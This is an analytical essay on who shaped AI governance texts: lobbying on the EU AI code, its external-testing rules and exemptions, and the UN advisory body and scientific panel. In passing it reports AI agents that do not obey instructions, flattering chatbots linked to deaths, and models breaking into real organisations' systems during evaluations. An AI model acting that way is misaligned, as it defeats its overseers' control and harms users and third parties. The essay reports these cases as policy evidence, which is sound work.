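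The Commission had denied structural favouritism when Corporate Europe Observatory criticised the earlier rounds. When the final code came out, Virkkunen said AI stakeholders had co-designed it and that it suited their needs. Benifei, one of the five MEPs, told Andrews's publication MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that providers had "obtained important concessions" and now had no excuse for ignoring the code.

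If the allegation is true, the companies had a considerable advantage, because they could object to exact wording while everyone else had to guess what the drafters were considering. But it would not show which clauses changed as a result. The American government was also pressing the Commission, and its mission to the EU had sent a letter criticising the code, as Corporate Europe Observatory noted in April. The Commission itself had promised in February that the code would impose no "extra burden". Company lobbying, American pressure and the Commission's own deregulatory agenda all favoured a less demanding code in those months.

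Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) shows that Microsoft sent the German economy ministry two more papers on the AI Act, on 6 and 23 June. National ministries were worth persuading because member states would help judge the finished code. The entries don't show that Microsoft had seen an unpublished draft, or even that the papers were about the code rather than other parts of the Act.

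### The energy inquiry

A dispute over the final code's wording on energy reporting continued into 2026. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption, and the first draft already included documentation of energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs gathered the documentation duties into a single form. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the final code seemed to exempt providers from energy reporting in some circumstances.

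The MEP first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, then opened an inquiry. She asked the Commission to address the energy clause and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements and how it would decide whether to give the code general validity. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March 2026. The inquiry does not mean that she found the complaint justified.

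Microsoft's April paper does not match the disputed clause closely enough to attribute the exemption to the company. In the paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove a related item on the form, but it was objecting to reports of the computing power a model uses when it runs after training. The MEP's complaint concerned energy consumption, which is a different quantity, and it also covered energy used in development.

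The Commission's answer also left it unclear who was responsible for the clause. The independent chairs had finished their work, and the Commission said it could not correct a single provision. The remaining chance to correct it is in the AI Office's periodic reviews of the code, the first of which is due by 2027, according to Torchio and Goodgeri. An influence that nobody noticed before July 2025 could therefore remain in the text for up to two years.

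### Declarations

The method works less well on declarations, whose drafts are rarely public. The main exception is the UN's Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and released a first draft that April, followed by several revisions. Readers can see which promises grew or shrank between versions, but they can seldom tell which delegation wanted a change, because governments negotiated the wording in meetings and the revised texts don't record who objected.

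The compact's drafts can still correct mistakes about timing. The first draft already included a scientific panel on AI, five months before the advisory body that proposed such a panel issued its final report. Governments adopted the compact in the same month that the final report came out, so someone comparing only the two finished documents might conclude that governments had copied the report. If the advisory body was the source, the idea must have passed through its interim report of December 2023 or through private conversations.

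There is no comparable series of public drafts for Bletchley. Sunak reportedly pushed for the phrase "catastrophic harm", and that dated request can be compared with the final text, but it covers only one phrase. For the rest, researchers have to look for similar wording in earlier documents. As with the Seoul commitments, this can identify the document that drafters worked from, but not who chose it.

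Influence on the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit is even harder to trace. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, and the British government said it did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or do enough to address national security. This explanation shows what one government failed to get, but not whether France, another delegation, a company or a nonprofit kept it out. Comparing the statement with the Bletchley Declaration doesn't answer this question, because a different host wrote the Paris text for a different group of signatories.

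## Evaluation organisations and the external-testing requirements they help write

Companies won several concessions in the EU code, but it still includes external evaluation, the testing of a model by people independent of the company that built it. Signatories with the most capable models must have qualified outsiders test those models before release, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The external-testing requirement creates work for people who know how to test models, and some researchers in the field tried to shape it. An evaluation nonprofit may sincerely believe that outside testing makes AI safer, but it also stands to gain contracts, access to unreleased models or influence with regulators if testing becomes compulsory. Yet if officials had ignored everyone with such an interest, they would have lost the advice of most people who had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

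### How the requirement entered the drafts

The AI Act leaves open who should test models for weaknesses. Recital 114, in its explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The chairs' first draft, from November 2024, went further. Its Sub-Measure 17.1, reproduced in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before they deployed a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators" could do the testing.

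The clause was one of the governance measures handled by the working group led by Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel. None of their official biographies listed a job at an evaluation organisation. But the chairs openly aimed to build up the supply of outside expertise from the beginning. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they made "support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem" one of six drafting principles and said they wanted to enable contributions from third parties, academics, civil society and governments.

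By the third draft, in March 2025, the requirement applied both before and after release, and a separate measure dealt with assessors' qualifications and their access to models, data and computing power. techUK (2025), a British trade association, told its members that companies releasing such models would need independent external experts to evaluate them. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters complained that the role of external evaluations was still unclear.

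### Google's and Microsoft's objections

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a short paper in Germany's lobbying register, names no author in its text, but the matching entry is Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google sent the paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025, while the second draft of the code was current. It was one of six documents on the code that the company sent to German ministries or members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025.

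Google objected that mandatory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose sensitive intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. It preferred "independent testing" but did not explain how this differed. It may have meant testing by a separate team inside the company, which recital 114 would allow, but that would not address the concern that a company was checking itself.

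Microsoft gave a fuller argument in April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It pointed out that recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It also said that few experts could assess systemic risks at the model level, and that nobody yet had well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. Microsoft concluded that compulsory assessment would use up limited resources without a clear benefit.

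Trade associations continued to object to external assessments. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, some industry bodies called those in the code's third draft "burdensome". A joint industry statement from May 2025, published by the internet providers' association EuroISPA (2025), still listed mandatory third-party involvement among its objections to the code.

The Commission can give an approved code general validity across the EU, and The Decoder's article noted that outside testing might then become compulsory for everyone. This strengthens the legal objection, which would be weak if companies could always decline to sign the code. The point about scarcity is harder to dismiss, because if there are few qualified testers, a strict rule could delay releases, and those testers would also have a strong position when negotiating access and fees.

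### Arguments for compulsory testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from advanced AI, used the same register to declare the opposite aim. Its *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) states in one sentence that the code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The institute first made the entry in June 2024, before the Commission had invited anyone to help write the code, but this wording comes from a version dated 30 June 2025.

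The Future of Life Institute campaigns more than it supplies tests, so it is unlikely to profit directly from the rule, but it does use the rule in its own work. Its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the final clause alongside a comparison of eight developers' testing practices, including those of three Chinese companies.

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), the most developed defence of external testing, appeared nine days after the third draft. Lisa Soder, of the think tank Interface, and Oueslati argued that model testing gives assessors so much discretion over methods that a company can easily arrive at a convenient result. They compared in-house testing to providers setting and marking their own exams.

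Soder and Oueslati answered the complaint that the field was too young for external assessment to be required. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo outside scrutiny every year, although the people who assess platforms were new to the work too. EU law also requires third-party assessment for ordinary products such as syringes and boilers. Soder and Oueslati thought the cost of external assessment would be minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. Small firms building on the models would benefit, because they lack the bargaining power to demand evidence of safety from a large provider.

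Their historical examples are less convincing. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that internal checks fail, but Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY. The companies paid these auditors, who missed or tolerated the fraud for years. Those cases show the danger of outsiders who depend on their client, a problem that any useful testing rule must solve. Boeing fits better, since its own employees did some of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

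Soder and Oueslati asked for competitions, grants and other public funding to create a market for evaluations, and said the code should give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter it. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would have limited a company's freedom to choose a lenient tester.

### What the drafters took from evaluation researchers

Evaluation researchers had a clearer influence on the standards for tests than on who should carry them out. Soder had also worked with three fellows at the policy institute RAND on *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a proposal whose main intended readers included the AI Office and the code's chairs and participants. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work.

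Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to have four qualities:

- internal validity, so that a result reflects the model and not a flaw in the method;
- external validity, so that the result says something about behaviour outside the test;
- reproducibility, so that others can obtain the same result from the same data, code and conditions;
- portability, so that different institutions can run the test on their own equipment.

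Signatories to the final code must meet the first three. Both texts also recommend "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation", and ask testers to disclose the environmental parameters they used and record how the test environment differs from the real world. With so many matches in one short passage, the drafters very probably worked from the proposal or from something based on it, although some of these ideas are common in research methods and the definition of reproducibility follows an older source.

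This influence did little for evaluators' income, because the standards apply to a company's in-house testers as well as to outsiders. Portability was the one quality for which Paskov and colleagues had named existing tools, made by METR and the UK institute, and the drafters left it out of their list. A requirement to use portable tests could have forced many testers to use those tools.

The researchers also proposed a standing taskforce of vetted independent researchers to keep the standards up to date. The AI Office chairs the taskforce that now helps companies apply the code, and its members are the companies that signed the code rather than the independent experts the researchers had proposed.

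METR (2025) wrote a free template safety framework that companies could copy without asking permission. METR based it on the third draft of the code, then updated it in August 2025 to follow the final version. The template has sections on qualified evaluation teams and independent external assessors. METR is itself an evaluator, so a company that adopts the template will be following METR's interpretation of rules that apply to its own field.

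### The final rule and its exemptions

According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code's safety chapter, external evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete at least before it places a model on the market. It supplements the company's own tests and applies to each systemic risk separately, so a company could need biologists for one risk and cybersecurity specialists for another.

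To qualify, external evaluators need significant expertise in the risk being tested, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential commercial information they need to see. For evaluation teams in general, the drafters accepted any one of three signs of competence: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. Established evaluators can easily meet the second, and newcomers can qualify through one of the others. Microsoft had warned that detailed credential requirements would favour a particular type of assessor.

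An independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its associated companies. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, supported by contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The definition doesn't specify how much income from one developer amounts to dependence, and it doesn't mention evaluators' donors, a separate source of possible bias.

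External evaluators should receive, as appropriate, the model's internal signals, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, and the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without express permission. This protects the tests, because a developer that recorded the questions could train its next model to pass them.

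The chapter requires signatories to provide adequate computing budgets and engineering support but does not specify whether they must also pay for the evaluators' labour. A company can therefore hire a commercial firm, work with a nonprofit that charges nothing or invite a government institute.

A signatory can go without external evaluation of a given risk in only two situations:

- The model is a "similarly safe or safer model".
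- The signatory cannot appoint any independent evaluator with adequate qualifications, although it started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and promptly notified those it found.

A company that relies on the failed search must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. The exemption closely resembles the one Soder and Oueslati had proposed, which would have applied only if a four-week (twenty-business-day) search found nobody. However, they published after the third draft, so they may have been supporting an idea already in circulation. The final version is also looser, because the public call is only an example of a sufficient search.

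The other exemption depends on comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find a replacement or complete the steps it skipped.

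Flagship models should rarely qualify for the exemption, because developers release them when they are more capable than their predecessors. But a model that was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the code's assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore exempt a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider tested. The developer makes the comparison itself, though it has to report on its risk assessment to the AI Office.

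Microsoft had suggested that the code should only encourage external assessment, and only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing models and its provider lacked enough internal expertise but could find qualified assessors. The final exemptions roughly correspond to the conditions about additional risk and available assessors. The drafters left out the condition about internal expertise, which would have almost always excused the largest developers. They also kept the testing compulsory, so evaluators and their supporters did better than Microsoft on the main point.

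After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Companies choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. These terms could help university researchers who have no contract with a developer, and an evaluator who wanted to keep competitors out would have had little reason to ask for them.

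### The organisations that could do the work

Nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes all test frontier models, and each has a different reason to please developers. METR, a nonprofit, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. It therefore has no sales to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. But its most important work requires access to unreleased models, which a developer could withdraw for any reason before the code.

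Commercial testers, such as Faculty and Advai, which worked with Britain's Taskforce, depend on paying customers. An ordinary fee need not make a firm dependent under the code's definition, but a small company that earned most of its income from one developer would have difficulty qualifying as independent, while a larger firm with other clients would find it easier. A rule meant to protect independence could therefore favour big consultancies over the specialists who know most about a particular risk.

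Government institutes are publicly funded, so the UK's AI Security Institute has no fees at stake, but it has relied on voluntary access, and its government also wants AI investment. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the Act allows it to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The chairs of the safety chapter doubted that it had enough staff, and when they published the final text, they urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

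### A rough estimate of demand

The same chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. The European Commission also describes it as relevant to a "small number" of providers. Although 28 companies and organisations signed the whole code, most of them do not build frontier models.

If each of the 5 to 15 providers releases one model a year that needs outside testing, and each model must be tested for the code's four specified risks, that makes 20 to 60 evaluations a year. If each evaluation occupies a team for the 20 business days in the code, the total is 400 to 1,200 team-days. With about 230 working days in a year, about two to five teams could do all the work.

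The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Three qualifying releases per provider would mean work for 5 to 16 teams. Evaluators may need longer than 20 days or may test several risks at once. Providers that refused to sign, such as Meta, would not be bound by this clause.

The number of qualified teams is also uncertain. Microsoft said there were few experts but gave no figure, and the supply differs by risk. METR's tests of whether a model can replicate itself and Apollo Research's work on deception both relate to loss of control. Soder and Oueslati noted that other risks require social scientists and disinformation experts. A developer might find several candidates for one risk and none for another, and could then use the failed-search exemption only for the second.

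On these figures, a handful of established organisations would gain the most, but the market would be modest. It would be much larger if the Act's computing threshold stayed where it is. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and two hundred models would require about 70 teams working all year. The chairs asked the Commission to use its powers to limit the obligations to the most advanced models. That would also have spared companies a burden, but people trying to enlarge the testing business would not recommend it.

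### Whether evaluators wrote a rule for themselves

The charge of self-interest has some merit, though none of the facts behind it were secret. Evaluation researchers aimed a proposal at the drafters, and some of its wording appears to have reached the final code. Defenders of compulsory testing openly wanted a new market. Two of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, Alexander Zacherl and Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped build the British government's testing institute and could be expected to believe in its methods.

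Defenders of the evaluators can reply that few other people had the necessary skill, and Microsoft agreed. Some evaluators also take no fees from companies, so the rule would bring them no revenue from the firms they test. This answers the suspicion of greed better than that of institutional ambition, because a nonprofit can want access, prestige and donations as much as a firm wants sales, and compulsory testing would help it get them.

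The content of the clause is better evidence. Signatories can choose from several kinds of evaluator, and they are released from the duty if they genuinely fail to find one. A self-serving rule would have defined qualified testers narrowly and made no such exception. The weakest part of the clause lets companies select their own testers, which benefits developers. An evaluator known for being strict may get fewer invitations, and nothing in the clause stops a company from hiring a more lenient competitor.

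The rule may nonetheless make evaluators less dependent on the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already used results from external evaluations in their risk assessments before deployment, but they did so voluntarily and could stop. Once a company has to find an outside evaluator, an established one can refuse poor terms with less fear of being shut out. This is the main reason to treat the rule as a check on the companies, even though it also benefits the evaluators.

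In September 2026, Dario Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see how it trains and uses its models over months, which a 20-day test before release cannot show. They would also rely on the company for day-to-day access and might come to share its staff's assumptions. Whether they met the code's standard of no "operational" dependence would depend on who paid them, who could remove them and whether they could publish without permission.

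Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. This strengthens the case for requiring strict security from everyone who runs such tests.

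## The UN advisory body on AI and the scientific panel it proposed

The European Commission required the chairs of its code to have no financial interest that could affect their impartiality. By contrast, a year earlier, in October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to a group that would advise him on governing AI worldwide, and made the Google executive one of its two chairs. The companies' own staff were helping to write the group's text, so the companies did not need sympathetic outsiders to represent their views in it.

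### The 39 members

Guterres gave the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence 12 months to recommend how countries should govern AI together. He chose its members from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society.

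The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* has a biography of each person. Sorting the members by their main post gives these totals:

| Sector | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, parliaments, courts and the UN | 10 | Artigas, Al Olama, Al-Abdulkarim, Aranha, Christmann, Gill, He, Ko, Thigo, Viveros |
| Companies | 6 | Manyika (Google), Murati (OpenAI), Crampton (Microsoft), Kitano (Sony), Rajani (Collinear AI), Bremmer (Eurasia Group) |
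| Universities and research institutes | 15 | Abramova, Benanti, Dignum, Ema, Hall, Krause, Martinez Posse, Myllymäki, Ndiaye, Nelson, Ramlal, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Schaake, Zeng, Zhang |
| Nonprofits and independents | 6 | Balicer, Birhane, Dad, Farahat, Harfoush, Sharma |
| Funders | 2 | Dhar, Tallinn |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sits on Saudi Arabia's Shura Council but also teaches computer science. Ran Balicer works for Israel's largest healthcare organisation, Mohamed Farahat is a legal consultant, and Rahaf Harfoush is an author who runs an institute of digital culture. Moving any of them to another row would not change the number of people from frontier developers.

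Three members worked at frontier AI companies. Besides Manyika, they were Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who ran its research, product and safety teams, and Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's responsible AI office. The other members from companies worked further from the frontier. Hiroaki Kitano was Sony's chief technology officer, Ian Bremmer ran a political-risk consultancy, and Nazneen Rajani was at Hugging Face when Guterres appointed her and later founded a start-up.

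*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list the UN issued with the announcement, also gives each member's nationality. Manyika appears under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania and Crampton under New Zealand, so anyone who judged the body's balance by its 33 countries would miss three employees of American technology companies.

Jaan Tallinn was the clearest example of a lab-adjacent expert on the advisory body. He helped build Skype, co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and funds groups working on catastrophic risks. He had also been an investor director of DeepMind. Rajani had led research on AI safety at Hugging Face, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded a centre for long-term AI. No member came from an evaluation nonprofit such as METR.

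The body also included people likely to distrust AI companies, such as Nighat Dad, who ran the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, and Abeba Birhane, then at the Mozilla Foundation. Birhane later co-wrote *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which called the joint influence of companies and governments an emergency.

### Rules for reaching agreement

Members served in a personal capacity, so Murati did not formally speak for OpenAI. They divided their early work among five groups covering opportunities, risks, interoperability, norms and values, and international institutions. The annex to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023) lists the groups but not their members, so outsiders cannot tell whether Murati worked on risks or opportunities. The terms of reference also provided for an executive committee that included every stakeholder group, which guaranteed the private sector a place.

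The members wrote the interim report in under two months, consulted for about five months and wrote the final report in under three months. They received more than 250 written submissions, held 18 specialist sessions with over 500 participants, and asked about 350 experts for their views on risk. Their engagements in 2024 included some in Davos, Silicon Valley and China, and at Mila, Bengio's institute. On 2 May they presented their work to the United States' National AI Advisory Committee. Manyika was the committee's vice-chair, according to his UN biography.

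Both reports state that they represent a "majority consensus" and that no member had to endorse every point. No single member could therefore veto a passage, and an executive could put her name to a report while disagreeing with parts of it. The statement does not record who disagreed or about what, so readers cannot trace disagreements as they can through successive drafts of the EU code.

A small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported the members, who included Gill. Donors, who are not named in the terms of reference, paid for this outside the UN's regular budget.

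### What changed between the two reports

In December 2023 the members proposed seven functions for international institutions, ordered from the softest, such as building scientific consensus, to the hardest, which included enforcing rules. In September 2024 they made seven recommendations. Matching the two lists by subject shows what became of each function:

| Interim function | Closest final recommendation | Change |
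|---|---|---|
| Assess AI's direction and risks, about every six months | A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and occasional special reports | Kept, in a narrower form |
| A global governance framework, endorsed at the UN | A policy dialogue twice a year | Softened |
| Common standards, safety and risk-management frameworks | An exchange to register and debate standards | Softened |
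| Help countries to develop and use AI | Parts of the capacity network and data framework | Merged |
| Share talent, computing power and data | A capacity network, a global fund and a data framework | Expanded |
| Monitor risks and coordinate emergency responses | Voluntary sharing of incidents at the dialogue | Mostly dropped |
| Compliance and accountability | None | Deferred |
| No separate function | An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Added |

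The advisory body seems to have dropped the harder functions largely because they would take too long to set up. In the interim report, its members divided the functions into 15 tasks and estimated the setup time for each. They gave more than 36 months to enforcement, to monitoring and verification, and to a shared emergency capacity that might include "off-switches". They gave 24 to 36 months to negotiating new norms, and at most 24 months to everything else. By the final report, they were looking for what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and they left the four slowest tasks out of their recommendations.

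The members had suggested rating existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from low risk to "untenable", and thought an institution could be ready to do this in 6 to 12 months. The mandate they later recommended for the scientific panel also left this out, covering AI's capabilities and risks only in general. They did suggest that the AI office prepare a risk taxonomy, but that sounds like a list of kinds of risk, not an assessment of particular products. The interim report had called for arrangements with companies on access to information, and the panel's recommended mandate has none. Lack of time doesn't explain these omissions. A panel of unpaid volunteers might have struggled to rate models that it had no right to inspect, but the arrangements with companies could have eased that problem.

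Three of the advisory body's seven recommendations are about sharing the means to build and use AI, which the drafters at Bletchley and Seoul had treated as secondary. Its members counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The fund they proposed would accept donated computing power and models from companies, and its board would include people from business, philanthropy, governments and civil society. Companies could gain customers and influence this way, though poorer countries would gain resources they could not otherwise afford.

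The data framework is the clearest case of outside comments making the text less favorable to companies. Respondents to the interim report complained that it included too little on how firms obtain training data and conceal its sources, and how this threatens rights and concentrates the market. In the final report, the members called the trade in training data "something of a 'wild west'" and recommended common standards on where the data comes from. But the proposed framework would create no new data rights, and its results need not be binding law.

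The advisory body had no members from evaluation nonprofits, but it used their vocabulary when it named risk thresholds and safety frameworks as an early priority for the policy dialogue. Its members had held a session on AI governance in Seoul in May 2024, the same month that companies there promised to publish such frameworks.

### The agency that the members declined to recommend

Guterres had invited the body to advise on a new international agency for AI. The members replied in the final report that the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". They added that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

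The members examined several models before reaching this view. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency, states share the benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees that nobody will turn it into weapons. The members thought the comparison limited, because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, largely controlled by states, whereas companies hold many of the most powerful AI capabilities. They also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide. They found civil aviation an imperfect guide because regulators can separate civilian from military aircraft more easily than civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI. Financial regulators offered an example of common rules without a treaty.

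The members said they might change their minds if they saw signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the AI of 2024, or faced the prospect of uncontrollable systems or systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. For the time being, they suggested that experts keep watch. But they also warned that AI systems act so fast that a government that waited for a threat to appear might respond too late. This warning weakens the case for waiting, and their only answer to it was regular assessments and meetings.

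### How much the company members mattered

The three members from frontier developers had an interest in these decisions. An agency with verification powers would have inspected their employers, and model ratings would have graded their employers' products. Neither proposal was adopted. Manyika was better placed than the others to influence the text, because a co-chair usually has a say in the agenda and the final wording.

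Guterres, however, had narrowed the options before the members began. His terms of reference required the body to respect existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI. That phrase favors companies, but the members did not write it. Governments' later conduct also supports the members' explanation for rejecting an agency. The General Assembly could have created one in 2025 without the body's advice, but it chose a panel and a dialogue.

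Other passages are hard to reconcile with company control. The members saw no justification for leaving decisions concentrated in the technology sector, and complained that compliance often depends on goodwill. They wrote that leaving governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would be deeply unfair to everyone else. A company can tolerate criticism more easily than an inspection, but executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did allow their names to appear on a document containing these criticisms. Only six of the 39 members came from companies, too few to stop a determined majority.

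The mixed membership probably diluted the views of the safety specialists at least as much. In the executive summary, the members mention people who fear extinction and cite the Center for AI Safety's statement. They then say they do not know which future is more likely and that they focused on near-term opportunities and risks. Tallinn's concerns remain mainly in the section on when to reconsider an agency.

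The evidence supports only a modest conclusion about the companies' influence. The recommendations are soft mostly because of the terms of reference and governments' reluctance, and broad because the members came from many professions and countries. The missing model ratings are the most likely sign of company influence, but no published source shows who removed them.

### From a recommendation to a vote

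Governments promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created it through Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. With the panel and the global dialogue, the Assembly had acted on the first two of the advisory body's seven recommendations. dpa-AFX's *UN Names New Independent International Scientific Panel On AI* (2026) credits the idea of the panel to Guterres's expert group. The group's interim report supports this, since it proposed an independent, expert-led process similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change four months before the first draft of the compact. But the climate panel was a familiar precedent, and others may have drawn the same comparison.

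The General Assembly kept more control over appointments this time. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He announced 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February.

Ukraine abstained in that vote over a Russian nominee, and Britain asked for published procedures. Neither the abstention nor the request concerned the nominees who worked for AI companies.

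| | Advisory body | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 39, from 33 countries | 40, from 37 countries |
| Term | 12 months | Three years, to February 2029 |
| Final choice of members | Secretary-General | General Assembly |
| Co-chairs | Artigas and Manyika | Bengio and Ressa |
| Known staff of frontier developers | Manyika, Murati, Crampton | Barral, Tadesse |
| Task | Recommend ways to govern AI | Assess the evidence |

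Malay Mail's *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, identified the panel's two company employees. Joelle Barral, who is French, is a senior director of research and engineering at Google DeepMind. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who is Ethiopian, is a principal research scientist in a Microsoft laboratory that works on sustainability, humanitarian problems and health. Both do research, whereas the advisory body's company members had held some of the most senior posts in their firms. A research scientist in such a laboratory is less likely than a chief technology officer to defend a corporate position, although Barral would still be judging evidence about her employer's main product.

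The panel's leadership has far more academic expertise in machine learning than the advisory body's did. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Four other members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to the network's own announcement (ELLIS, 2026). Sonia Livingstone, of the London School of Economics, is an authority on children's rights online.

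A Google executive co-chaired the first group, and the co-president of a safety nonprofit focused on catastrophic risk now co-chairs the second. The members' employers alone don't show how independent they are, however, and Ahmed has alleged that some members have close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The panel's first report

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was scheduled to begin in Geneva. Its members had been appointed less than five months earlier. According to Xinhua, the report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

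According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This is a more demanding standard than the advisory body's majority. It makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it also favours well-studied harms over new ones and could let a sizeable minority keep out a conclusion it disliked, though two company employees could hardly do so alone.

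Several of the findings were unwelcome to frontier developers. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported that the members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already did not. The members linked chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. They estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reported their conclusion that governments needed stronger independent evaluation and common standards. Evaluation nonprofits have wanted the same, which may reflect their influence or the lack of any other way to check the companies' claims.

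Several news accounts quoted Bengio's remark that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. He said this in a statement about the report, so it is not necessarily the panel's agreed text. In the passage that The Standard reproduced, the members list harm to users' mental health, destructive uses, and social, economic and environmental effects before the problem of control. Readers who took the remark for a panel finding could think the members more concerned about catastrophe than that passage suggests, which matters to critics of the panel's priorities.

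Even so, the findings on control go well beyond the advisory body's position in 2024, which was that the prospect of uncontrollable systems might justify moving towards an agency. Two years later, the panel it had proposed reported that nobody had reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. By the advisory body's own standard, this gave governments a reason to reconsider creating an agency.

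Taking up that question could damage the panel's credibility. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, described the difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments need scientific assessments that account for political realities, he wrote, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and an institution that fails to balance these needs loses its authority.

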